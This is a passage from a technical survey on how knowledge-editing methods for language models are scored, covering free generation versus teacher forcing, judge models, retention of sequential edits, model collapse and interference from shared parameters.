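| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
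| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |

Harder questions can't explain the drop, since edit success on QAEdit was also 95.6% under the usual scoring.

The averages make the typical method look worse than it was, because GRACE never got above 4% under WILD and WISE ranged from 2% to 52%. The other methods average 64% on ZsRE, 78% on CounterFact and 56% on QAEdit. Those figures are still far below 96%, but they mean a single ROME or MEMIT edit usually worked even under the stricter test.

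Some scores rose under WILD. On CounterFact's reworded prompts, MEMIT's score rose from 53.9% to 58.3% on Mistral-7b, and ROME's from 42.2% to 49.1% on Llama-3-8b. CounterFact's answers are often a single word, so the token match ratio gives little partial credit that WILD could take away. A judge can also accept an answer that comes after a few other words, while the token match ratio requires it to come first.

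### Which part of the scoring matters most

To find which parts of the scoring accounted for the lost points, Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions, changing one part at a time. The table's scores are for answers cut off at the target's length, except in rows marked "natural stopping".

| Prompt | Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
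| Bare question | Teacher forcing, token match | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Bare question | Free generation, token match | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
| Bare question | Free generation, judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Bare question | Free generation, judge, natural stopping | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
| With instruction | Teacher forcing, token match | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
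| With instruction | Free generation, token match | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| With instruction | Free generation, judge | 0.751 | 0.789 | 0.707 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| With instruction | Free generation, judge, natural stopping | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

With the bare question as the prompt, ROME loses 1.8 points when the tester stops supplying the correct tokens, another 1.3 when a judge replaces the token match ratio, and another 47.6 when the answer is no longer cut off at the target's length. For WISE, the losses are 14.3, 6.5 and 65.4 points. In this setting, then, cutting the answer to the target's length inflates the score far more than supplying the correct tokens does. FT-M shows this most clearly, with a perfect score in the first three rows and 0.202 in the fourth.

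The leaked tokens matter more with the instruction. Switching to free generation lowers ROME's score by 7.9 points, MEMIT's by 12.1 and WISE's by 24.6. Letting the model stop naturally still causes the largest single drop for FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE.

GRACE, the exception, scores 0.998 with teacher forcing on the bare question. Its score falls to 0.412 when the instruction is placed before the question, and to 0.036 when the model also generates freely. The added instruction probably moves most questions outside the radius of GRACE's stored edits, so the original model answers them. If so, 0.412 is roughly what teacher forcing gives an unedited model on questions it gets wrong.

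The size of each loss may depend on the order of the changes. The token match ratio can't compare answers of different lengths, so Yang and colleagues had to introduce the judge before changing the stopping rule.

### Does a model that fails to stop lack the fact?

The main objection to this decomposition is that a model may have learned the new fact and simply keep writing after stating it. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of extra text. One model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. Another gave the target answer, Mary Kom, but extended it into an irrelevant sentence about boxing and the Olympics. A third, asked for the date on which April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

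A user would still learn the right name from the first answer, but might be misled by the third. The judge marks the first wrong too, because its instructions include a correct answer repeated four times as an example to mark as incorrect. Part of ROME's fall from 0.954 to 0.478 therefore comes from this rule. Yang and colleagues don't give counts for the three kinds of answer, so we can't tell how large that part is.

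Their table contains evidence that much of the problem is formatting. With natural stopping, the same FT-M edits score 0.202 on the bare question and 0.528 with the instruction. So for at least about a third of the questions, the edited model gave an acceptable answer only when the prompt made it clear that a short answer should follow.

In *EtCon*, which proposes an "edit-then-consolidate" method, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether edited models hold facts they fail to express. They made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time, then let the model write full answers. It got 16.6% right after editing with FT-M and 18.7% with AlphaEdit. They then used reinforcement learning to train the edited models on the models' own answers to the edit questions, rewarding answers that matched the target, followed the format, added nothing extra and stayed consistent.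 Accuracy rose to 62.9% for FT-M and 50.4% for AlphaEdit, while the same training raised the unedited model's accuracy only from 2.8% to 5.2%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the edits had stored the facts and that the second stage taught the model to use them. The control supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. This kind of training can reinforce a right answer only after the model produces one, and the model gets eight attempts at a question in each round. At least one of the eight will be right 57% of the time if each attempt has a 10% chance, but less than 1% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance. The unedited model may have failed to improve only because it almost never produced the target answer. The edits must have made the right answers more likely, but the experiment doesn't show that the edits alone had stored 62.9% of them.

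Some failures really are lost knowledge. After 1,000 QAEdit edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.0%, and the second stage left it at 0.0%.

If later edits damage a model's ability to end an answer, every earlier edit can appear to fail at once, even though the model can still retrieve the facts. An evaluator can distinguish this problem from lost facts by saving the full output and scoring both whether the first answer is right and whether the whole output is acceptable. The second score is the one that matters to a user, and the difference between the scores shows how much of the failure comes after a right answer.

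### What the unedited model scores

A high teacher-forced score also looks less impressive next to the unedited model's score. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 ZsRE questions before and after editing, and scored the answers in several ways. Pohl and colleagues had run a similar test on GPT-J with batches of 16 edits, where "free generation" meant looking for the target in the next 20 tokens. The last column below divides the gain by the largest gain possible from the unedited score.

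| Edit method and scoring | Unedited | Edited | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, teacher forcing | 45.7% | 96.2% | 50.4 | 93% |
| AlphaEdit, free generation, exact match | 18.1% | 78.0% | 59.9 | 73% |
| AlphaEdit, free generation, judge | 34.0% | 84.4% | 50.4 | 76% |
| MEMIT, teacher forcing | 27.8% | 72.7% | 44.9 | 62% |
| MEMIT, free generation | 6.6% | 62.9% | 56.3 | 60% |

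Teacher forcing clearly overstates how often an edited model would give the right answer, but whether it overstates the improvement from editing depends on the method and on the free-generation test. Under teacher forcing, the unedited Llama model already scores nearly half the maximum. Because the score is raised before the edit as well as after, AlphaEdit gains fewer points with teacher forcing than with free generation and exact match. Measured as a share of the possible gain, however, AlphaEdit's improvement is much larger under teacher forcing, while MEMIT's is nearly the same under both.

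(Gu and colleagues label both of their first two measures "exact match". With top-choice decoding, a strict match on every target token would give the same result with or without teacher forcing, so their teacher-forced figure probably includes partial credit.)

The choice of measure also changes the gaps between methods. AlphaEdit leads RLEdit by 2.6 points with teacher forcing, 5.5 with exact match and 25.5 with the judge. RLEdit's score falls from 72.5% with exact match to 58.9% with the judge. This drop is odd because a judge should normally accept more variation in wording. The likely reason is that the judge was given longer outputs and rejected some because of what came after the answer.

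### How far to trust a judge

Gu and colleagues argue that this use of judges introduces bias because it compares a long text with a short answer. Most editing targets have fewer than five tokens, while evaluation templates often let the model write up to 512. Gu and colleagues also note that a judge's results depend heavily on its instructions.

For short outputs, the choice between a judge and exact match affects scores much less than the stopping rule does. Yang and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3-8b with answers cut at the target's length. ROME scored 0.954 with the judge and 0.903 with exact match, while WISE scored 0.700 and 0.646. The largest gap, for GRACE, was about 9 points. This comparison doesn't show how reliable the judge is on long, repetitive outputs, where most of the loss occurred.

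Pohl and colleagues compared automatic scoring with human raters, who read answers to 200 prompts and decided whether the first answer given was correct. At 24 tokens, a judge model with 32 billion parameters agreed with the raters on 90% to 96% of answers, depending on the dataset. Searching for the target string agreed on 88% to 92%, and a judge with 7 billion parameters on only 63% to 76%. A weak judge can therefore be less accurate than string matching, and with a sample this small, the stronger judge's lead over string matching may be due to chance. The prompts were also harder than average, because in three quarters of them at least one editor produced the target only late in its output.

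String matching becomes less accurate as outputs get longer, and false positives rise after about 30 tokens. One prompt was about where Alcide De Gasperi had worked, and the target was Rome. The output described his career in the Italian parliament and then gave Rome as his birthplace, which counted as a match.

Training against a string match can teach a model to make such errors. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding extra content, a model asked for Fernando Santos's citizenship gave both the United States, the target, and Portugal. Without the reward for consistency, it gave the United States and then "corrected" itself to Portugal. A search for the target would pass both answers. Li and colleagues explicitly instruct their judge to fail both, which is a good reason to use a judge when a method has trained on the same kind of string match that the test would use.

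### From short answers to paragraphs

Concern about short-answer scoring predates the *Mirage* study. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write two articles for each edit, one about the subject and one about something closely related to it. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second article might be about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where the tower stands. They then scored the articles from 1 to 7 using a smaller model they had trained on ratings from GPT-4 and people.

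On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME raised agreement with the edit from 2.2 to 5.4 but lowered agreement with other known facts about the subject from 3.5 to 1.9. MEMIT's results were nearly identical. In one article, an edited model attributed the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple, a contradiction that a test can't detect if it stops after the first few tokens.

The usual short-answer scores correlated only weakly with these ratings. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.17 for how well the articles reflected the edit, and mostly close to zero for whether they agreed with other facts and whether they contradicted themselves or each other.

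These weak correlations have other possible causes. Human raters agreed poorly on the survey, with a reliability of 0.348 (1 is perfect agreement), and noisy ratings lower any correlation. If nearly all edits pass the short test, its scores also vary too little to correlate strongly with other measures. But the fall in factual agreement under ROME and MEMIT doesn't depend on these correlations. Rosati and colleagues tested only single edits, and they call the effect of many edits on long texts an open question.

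### How newer papers score edits

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use free generation, but in different ways. Li and colleagues follow WILD most closely. They prompt the model to reason step by step, let it generate until it stops, and have GPT-4.1 judge the final answer. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report results from both teacher forcing and free generation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) replaces the usual probability comparisons with generated text, so that the same test works whether or not a model generates text from left to right. *HoReN* also uses free generation but keeps the token match ratio.

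| Source | Where the answer ends | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Where the model stops | The judge accepts the final answer |
| Jung and colleagues | After at most 16 tokens | The target appears anywhere |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | At the length of the longer of the old and new answers | The target appears anywhere, ignoring case |
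| *HoReN* | At the target's length | Share of tokens that match the target |

Only the first of these fully removes the length leak. *HoReN* removes the leaked tokens but still cuts the answer where the target ends, which was the more harmful leak in the bare-question experiment by Yang and colleagues. A fixed length is a bigger hint for a diffusion model because it starts with a set number of blanks to fill, whereas an ordinary model is given no information about where the tester will cut its output.

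Jung and colleagues' side-by-side scores show how much the ranking of methods can depend on this choice. They edited facts one at a time from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing multi-step reasoning about edited facts, and scored the model after all the edits. Their own method is GLIME.

| Model | Method | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 0.912 | 0.604 |
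| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GLIME | 0.937 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 0.986 | 0.201 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GLIME | 0.958 | 0.772 |

On the Llama model, GLIME's lead grows from 2.5 points with teacher forcing to 22.6 with free generation. On the Qwen model, AlphaEdit leads by 2.8 points with teacher forcing but trails by 57 with free generation.

Teacher forcing explains only part of these differences. The free-generation test also puts each prompt into the model's chat format and searches the output for the target instead of computing a token match ratio. AlphaEdit's result on Qwen suggests that the format matters. AlphaEdit scored 0.201 on the original edit prompts but 0.389 on reworded ones, although rewording normally makes a test harder. The original prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "jazz was created in the country of", while the reworded ones are questions,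 which suit a chat model better.

Searching for the target string can also count bad answers as successes. After 1,000 edits, the WISE model answered a question about a film director's citizenship with "Canada" repeated five times. Jung and colleagues mark this as a failure in their discussion of examples, but their automatic rule would count it as a success because Canada was the target. When they had GPT-4o judge the answers from GLIME on the Llama model, GLIME's edit success fell modestly, from 0.830 to 0.775. This was still well above AlphaEdit's 0.604 under the more lenient string search.

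A teacher-forced test can also skip the reasoning of models that reason before answering. *CRANE* (2026) describes a vision-language model edited to identify a picture of the UNAM Central Library as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the model predicted the new answer almost perfectly. When it could reason freely, it recognized the library, rejected the edited fact and gave the original answer. *CRANE* therefore uses a judge to check whether the reasoning uses the edited fact, as well as checking the answer. This test is demanding when the edit is false and contradicts the picture, since a good model should arguably reject such an edit.

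Even a correct answer in free generation may not mean that the new fact has replaced the old one. Gu and colleagues also gave their edited models a multiple-choice question with the old and new answers as options. The unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model chose it 79.4% of the time, close to AlphaEdit's exact-match score of 78.0%. After editing with RLEdit, the model chose it only 41.9% of the time, although RLEdit's exact-match score was 72.5%. RLEdit's lower multiple-choice score may partly reflect a failure to generalize beyond the prompt format used for editing, but a user could run into that failure too.

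Scores from different free-generation tests are not yet comparable. For unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE, Gu and colleagues report 34.0% with a judge, while Li and colleagues report 2.8%. They used different prompts and judge instructions, and may also have used different target answers. Some targets in the ZsRE records that Jung and colleagues used are deliberately false, such as that the software library OpenCV is written in Java. An edited score of 50% would be a gain of 16 points in Gu and colleagues' test and about 47 in Li and colleagues' test.

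## Measuring whether earlier edits survive later ones

Even under a strict scoring rule, an edit can pass right after the tester makes it and fail 500 edits later, so a test of many edits has to score each one more than once. Papers often score all the edits together at the end and report one average, so readers can't tell which edits failed or when.

### The retention table

To follow edits over time, divide them into $G$ groups of equal size and make the groups in order. After each group, score that group and all the earlier ones. Let $R(i,j)$ be the success rate on group $j$ after group $i$ has gone in. With three groups, the results form a triangle:

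| Model scored after | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | $R(1,1)$ | | |
| Group 2 | $R(2,1)$ | $R(2,2)$ | |
| Group 3 | $R(3,1)$ | $R(3,2)$ | $R(3,3)$ |

Each column follows one group as later edits arrive. Four measures come from this table and the pass-or-fail records behind it:

- Immediate success is the average of the diagonal, $R(j,j)$, where each group has only just gone in.
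- Final success is the average of the bottom row, $R(G,j)$.
- Loss by age is the drop $R(j,j)-R(G,j)$, set against the number of groups that came after group $j$.
- Retention is the share of edits that passed when made and still pass at the end.

Yang, Tang and colleagues split 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct into five random groups of 200 and reported how well each group survived after FT-M had made all the edits. They also tracked groups of this kind when FT-M cycled through all the edits instead of finishing each one before starting the next.

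| Final success of FT-M | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing each edit in turn | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Cycling through all edits | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

FT-M's average success was 0.76, but it had nearly all of its newest edits right and only about half of its oldest. The paper describes the early groups' initial success as high without giving a number. If every group started at 0.96, as group 5 did, success fell by 0.10 after 200 later edits, 0.20 after 400, 0.25 after 600 and 0.45 after 800. The last drop, in group 1, is almost half of the group's successful edits.

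The bottom row alone would not prove that FT-M forgot anything, because a method that forgets nothing but gets better at making edits as the sequence goes on could produce the same five numbers. Ruling this out requires the earlier rows, which show that the early groups started high and then declined. The cycling result also makes it unlikely that group 1 contained harder facts.

Yang, Sun and colleagues used the same design to test MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, with 100 QAEdit questions in five batches of 20. Success on the first batch started high and fell sharply as they added later batches. MEMIT also quickly became less effective at making new edits. With 20 edits per batch, the standard error is about 11 percentage points when success is near 50%, so the test can detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

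### Getting retention right

Dividing final success by immediate success gives only an approximation of retention, because some edits that fail at first pass later. Suppose 80 of 100 edits pass when made and 60 pass at the end, but 10 of those 60 had failed at first. The ratio is 75%, although only 50 of the original 80 survived, which is 62.5%. To calculate retention exactly, a tester has to save a pass or fail for each edit at each checkpoint. If $s_e(i)$ is 1 when edit $e$ passes after group $i$ and 0 otherwise, retention for group $j$ is

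$$\frac{\sum_{e\in j} s_e(j)\,s_e(G)}{\sum_{e\in j} s_e(j)}.$$

When a paper gives only group averages, a reader can still put limits on retention. If a share $a$ of a group passed at first and a share $b$ passed at the end, then the share that passed both times is between $a+b-1$ and the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Dividing these limits by $a$ gives the limits on retention. For FT-M's first group, with $a$ assumed to be 0.96 and $b=0.51$, retention must be between 49% and 53%. The limits are much wider when many edits fail at first.

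A very high final average also limits how badly any one group can have done. If the average over $G$ equal groups is $F$, no group can be below $1-G(1-F)$. An average of 99.5% over 20 groups means that the worst group kept at least 90% of its edits. An average of 76% over five groups gives no such limit, because all the failures could be in two groups, one of which lost every edit. In a sequence of 5,000 edits, losing the entire first batch of 100 lowers the average by only two percentage points.

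In the bottom row, group 1 is the oldest group, but it is also the only one that went into an unedited model, which might make its edits more or less durable. A tester can separate this effect from age by measuring how much each group's score drops after the same number of later groups. For a gap of two groups, this means comparing $R(3,1)$, $R(4,2)$ and $R(5,3)$ with the diagonal scores $R(1,1)$, $R(2,2)$ and $R(3,3)$. If the drop grows along the sequence, edits made in a heavily edited model fade faster than edits made early on.

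The full table needs $n(G+1)/2$ tests for $n$ edits in $G$ groups, compared with $n$ for the bottom row. For 1,000 edits, that is 3,000 tests with five groups and 5,500 with ten. Checking every earlier edit after each new one would take 500,500 tests. When free generation and a judge model make each test compute-intensive, a tester can test a random sample from each group instead, as long as the sample stays the same from row to row.

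Some published scores don't measure whether edits survive later ones. The reliability formula in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* scores the $t$-th edit on the model right after that edit, then averages over $t$. An editor could therefore score 100% even if each edit erased the previous one. The paper plots forgetting separately, and readers need to see that plot alongside the reliability score.

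### Gradual loss, then a break

Gupta and colleagues measured how many earlier edits a model forgets as it receives new ones. They say they were the first to link these editing methods to catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier learning when a network learns something new. In their ROME runs, they checked after every 10 edits how many previously successful edits no longer worked. Each sample contained at most one edit per subject, so contradictory edits can't explain the losses.

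Immediate success was a poor guide to retention. Fine-tuning with a cap on the weight change made new edits about as reliably as ROME, but the model kept only a handful of earlier edits at any time. A tester who looked only at the diagonal would have judged the two methods nearly equal. MEND failed on both immediate success and retention, and in every sample the model had lost all its earlier edits before the hundredth edit.

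ROME lost earlier edits only slowly until its breaking point. MEMIT, also applied one fact at a time, sometimes failed to make new edits even early on, but it lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. It also reached its breaking point later, after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J (in a sample extended to 2,000) and about 4,000 on GPT-2 XL, which has only a quarter as many parameters. These results cover one method on two old models, but they don't support the idea that a larger model can automatically take more edits.

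The losses were probably larger than the curves suggest because the study used the pairwise probability score, which a lost edit would still pass about half the time if its effect had become random. Suppose 80% of earlier edits pass. If every lost edit passes or fails at random, only 60% survive, since half of the other 40% pass by chance. If the model instead returns to its original preference for the old answer, lost edits nearly always fail, and about 80% survive. The true figure should be between 60% and 80%.

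The researchers also tested the edited models on four language tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognizing paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They used 200 balanced examples per task, with a few worked examples in each prompt, and tested about every 10 edits. With ROME, scores declined gradually before dropping to zero at the breaking point. In one GPT-J sample, the decline was already large well before that point. With MEND, all four scores fell to zero within 100 edits.

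MEMIT mostly preserved GPT-J's scores up to the model's breaking point. GPT-2 XL, however, lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before its breaking point, which testing only the edits would not have revealed.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A model can score zero just by giving the same wrong label every time, so a zero alone doesn't show that the model writes nonsense. Text samples show that GPT-J did write nonsense after the break. When asked to continue a sentence about the channel that aired *The Tonight Show*, it wrote "CBS" dozens of times.

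### One fatal edit or many small ones

A model can break suddenly because of one bad edit or because damage has built up until one more edit is too much. To tell these apart, Gupta and colleagues applied the edit that seemed to have broken the model as the first edit to a fresh copy, and checked whether that copy broke too.

With ROME, a single edit disabled a fresh copy of the model and moved the edited layer about as far as it had moved when the model broke in the original sequence. With MEMIT, the same control left the model intact, so the damage depended on the earlier edits.

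This helps explain why ROME's breaking point varied so much between samples. If one fact in 500 were fatal, a run would have a 10% chance of breaking within about 50 edits and a 10% chance of lasting beyond about 1,150. ROME's results fit this pattern. MEMIT's breaking points were much more similar across samples on the same model, as expected if damage accumulates. So ROME's breaking point mostly measured how soon a fatal fact turned up in the sample, rather than how many edits the model could hold.

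The fatal facts turned out to be a fault in the code. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), by Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, traced the single-edit collapses to an inconsistent use of keys. ROME's method calls for a subject key $\bar k$ averaged over many short prefixes placed before the subject. The code used this averaged key in some parts of the update and the key from the bare prompt, $k$, in others. The denominator of the update, which should be $\bar k^\top C^{-1}\bar k$, then becomes

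$$\bar k^\top C^{-1} k.$$

The intended denominator is always positive, but the mixed one can be close to zero when the two keys differ enough. A denominator 400 times too small makes the update 400 times too large.

Correcting ROME's code removed one cause of sudden collapse, but damage still accumulated over long sequences of edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues used a corrected version, C-ROME, for all the scores they report as ROME. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, each of the three models they edited with it answered only 0.1% of QAEdit questions correctly. Strict scoring can't fully explain this, because scores were only 3% to 11% even under teacher forcing.

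### What survives 1,000 edits

The same experiment tested all six methods from the paper's single-edit tests. It made edits one at a time, following the protocol of GRACE and *Transformer-Patcher* (2023), which adds one neuron for each mistake it corrects. The table compares the WILD scores for two of the three models with those for single edits to fresh copies.

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat, single edits | Llama-2-7b-chat, after 1,000 | Mistral-7b, single edits | Mistral-7b, after 1,000 |
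|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% | 53.1% | 56.2% | 45.4% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 55.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 56.3% | 0.2% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

FT-M averaged 40.5% over the three models after 1,000 edits. The paper gives 9.3% as the average for all the other methods, but its results show that this figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 2.8%, so FT-M's lead is larger than reported.

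A retention score needs the initial success score next to it. GRACE kept the largest share of its single-edit score here, with WISE close behind at 90% on Llama-2-7b-chat, but nearly all of GRACE's edits had already failed under this scoring rule when they were made alone.

(The comparison between columns is not exact, because the sequence used only questions that all three models had got wrong. This may be why WISE appears to improve on Mistral-7b.)

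The scoring rule also affects how much forgetting a test can detect. For FT-M on Llama-3-8b, the score after the sequence was lower than the score for single edits by 7.5 points under teacher forcing and by 33.1 points when the model wrote its own answers. Teacher forcing can hide the loss because a decayed edit may still get partial credit for its later tokens.

### Forgotten, blocked or never learned

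An edit can fail a test at the end of a sequence for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Later edits may have erased it, earlier edits may have prevented it from working, or the method may be unable to make it even in a fresh model. To tell these apart, a tester needs three scores for each edit: alone in a fresh copy of the model, right after it is made in the sequence, and at the end of the sequence.

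| Alone | When made in the sequence | At the end | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The method can't make this edit |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | Earlier edits blocked it |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | Later edits erased it |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | It survived |

Blocking and erasing are both interference, but only erasing is forgetting. These labels aren't conclusive, because a broken model fails on every edit regardless of that edit's history. A broken model usually fails on all groups of edits at once, including the newest, while ordinary forgetting affects the oldest groups most.

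Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, come close to this design. They taught models that handle images and text to name cultural objects and practices that the models had failed to recognize in pictures, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. They first tested each edit alone. They then applied a sequence of edits to Qwen3-VL (4B) and compared success on the oldest and newest quarters of the edits.

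The table includes three fine-tuning methods. FT-V trains the module that connects the image encoder to the language model. FT-T trains the language model's last layer, and DPO trains that same layer to prefer the right answer over the model's earlier mistake. The table also includes two versions of WISE: WISE-T, which routes inputs by their text, and WISE-V, which routes them by their image.

| Method | Alone | Newest quarter | Oldest quarter |
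|---|---|---|---|
| FT-V | 98.5% | 53.6% | 8.8% |
| FT-T | 100.0% | 54.4% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 99.8% | 56.8% | 16.8% |
| WISE-T | 100.0% | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| WISE-V | 83.8% | 31.2% | 29.6% |

With the fine-tuning methods, the model clearly forgot older edits. With FT-V, it got more than half of the newest edits right but fewer than one in ten of the oldest. WISE did about equally badly on both, so the age of the edits can't explain its failures. The single-edit scores show that WISE could learn these edits, since WISE-T got every one right when each was made alone, but only about a quarter right when the edits accumulated. Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that WISE's failures are consistent with interference among the accumulated edits, and the results support this.

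Comparing old and new edits would miss a second loss in the fine-tuning results. On the newest quarter of edits, FT-V already scored about 45 points below its single-edit score, roughly as much as it lost between the newest and oldest quarters. Some of that 45-point gap may be blocking and some may be rapid forgetting, because most edits in the newest quarter had others after them. Scoring each edit right after it was made would have separated the two.

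The paper doesn't state how many edits this comparison covered. All ten quarter scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which would fit 125 tests per quarter, or 25 edits in each of the study's five random orders. That suggests a sequence of 100 edits. Such a short sequence would also explain how FT-T and DPO could still score above 50% on new edits here, when both fell to nearly zero after 250 edits. With 125 tests per quarter, the standard error is about 4 points, so WISE's small differences between the old and new quarters could easily be due to chance.

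Combined scores can hide these failures. In the same study, GRACE's average over several metrics stayed flat as edits accumulated because its locality was nearly perfect throughout, but its edits never generalized and became less reliable over time.

The single-edit control is worth running even when it can't cover every edit. For a method that changes weights, a tester can restore the original weights before each new edit, which takes about as long as the editing part of the sequence. The control should use the same facts, prompts and scoring rule as the sequence. A random sample of 200 edits gives a standard error of at most 3.5 points, which is easily small enough to detect gaps like those in the table.

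### Tracing a failure to shared parameters

A test can show that later edits erased an earlier one without showing how. The linear memory model predicts that edits interfere where their keys overlap, but in most networks every edit overlaps with every other to some degree, so it is hard to tell which later edits caused the loss.

Some new language models look up short word sequences, called n-grams, in a large table of learned vectors and feed the results into the network. In *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an edit changes only the vectors for the n-grams that end at the last token of the subject. Two edits share parameters only if they use the same n-gram, such as "of Alex", so a tester can list exactly which edits overlap.

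A small example shows why sharing matters. Suppose edit 1 uses a shared vector and a private one, edit 2 uses the same shared vector and a different private one, and the network adds up the vectors it finds. Edit 1 needs a total change $\delta_1$ and edit 2 needs $\delta_2$. If each is solved on its own with equal penalties on both vectors, each puts half its change on the shared vector. When both updates go in, edit 1 receives

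$$\tfrac12\delta_1+\tfrac12\delta_1+\tfrac12\delta_2=\delta_1+\tfrac12\delta_2,$$

so half of the other edit's change leaks into it. Solving for both together removes the leak, because the private vectors can make up the difference.

Cai and colleagues tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in the n-gram table. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. When they solved for each batch jointly, edit success on ZsRE was 97.3%. When they solved for each wording separately, it fell to 57.4%. This is strong evidence that conflicts over shared vectors can make edits fail. The conflicts arose both between different facts and between wordings of the same fact, since each fact had up to five wordings.

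The joint solution covers only the edits within a batch, so later batches could still overwrite earlier ones. On CounterFact, final success over all 2,000 edits was 99.5%, or about 10 failures. Even if all 10 were in the first batch, 90% of that batch would have survived. The ZsRE results support a weaker conclusion because the unedited model scored 36.9% on the edit prompts, so an editor whose changes had all disappeared would still seem to have kept more than a third of them.

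The researchers also looked for the source of the damage to unrelated facts and found that over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved n-grams whose vectors had changed. That percentage needs to be compared with the percentage for questions that the model still answered correctly. If the latter were 90%, the presence of changed vectors would hardly distinguish errors from correct answers. Any count of how many failed edits share parameters with other edits needs the same kind of comparison.

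Disabling updates gives better evidence than counting. Cai and colleagues disabled the updates for one fact and measured whether the model still gave the new answer. Success fell almost as far as when they disabled every update in the model. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen updates, matched for n-gram length, made no difference. So the model was using the updates made for that fact.

The reverse experiment would test for interference directly. A tester would keep the failed edit's own updates, disable those of the other edits that share its vectors, and check whether the right answer returns. With ROME or MEMIT, a tester can save each weight change and later subtract a suspected one. If the failed edit then recovers, the subtracted change probably caused the failure. This test is only approximate, because the method computed all later edits with the suspected change in place.

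For ordinary weight edits, *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* uses a less direct measure, the overlap between updates as a function of their distance in the sequence. For each pair of edits, it calculates the cosine between the two updates and the overlap between the weights each changed most, then averages each result over all pairs that are equally far apart. If overlap stays high at long distances, new edits are still changing the same weights as much older ones and may overwrite those earlier edits.

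The evidence for that pattern is thin because it comes from 10 MEND edits to one model. Ten edits provide nine pairs at a distance of one but only one pair at a distance of nine. MEND also produces every update with the same trained networks, which might make its updates look alike for reasons that don't apply to other methods.

Similar updates are also not quite the same as interfering edits. In the linear memory model, write two updates as $\Delta_1=a_1k_1^\top$ and $\Delta_2=a_2k_2^\top$, where $k$ is the subject's key and $a$ is the scaled change to the output. The cosine between the updates is the cosine between $a_1$ and $a_2$ multiplied by the cosine between $k_1$ and $k_2$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are at right angles, the updates have a cosine of zero even when the keys are identical. But the second edit still shifts the output for the first subject by

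$$\Delta_2k_1=a_2\,(k_2\cdot k_1),$$

which can be large. The overlap measure would miss this case completely.

A tester can measure the shift itself instead. Save the key $k_i$ and the requested change $r_i$ when edit $i$ goes in, and let $\Delta_j$ be the weight change made by each later edit $j$. The accumulated disturbance, relative to the size of the original request, is

$$D_i=\frac{\left\lVert\sum_{j>i}\Delta_j k_i\right\rVert}{\lVert r_i\rVert}.$$

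If edits with a high $D_i$ fail much more often than edits of the same age with a low $D_i$, overlapping keys probably cause much of the forgetting. Otherwise, changes in lower layers may have altered the key that reaches the edited layer, which can't be detected from a saved key. Damage elsewhere in the model may also prevent it from using a value that the edited layer still returns correctly.

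## Choosing locality prompts: which side effects the usual questions miss

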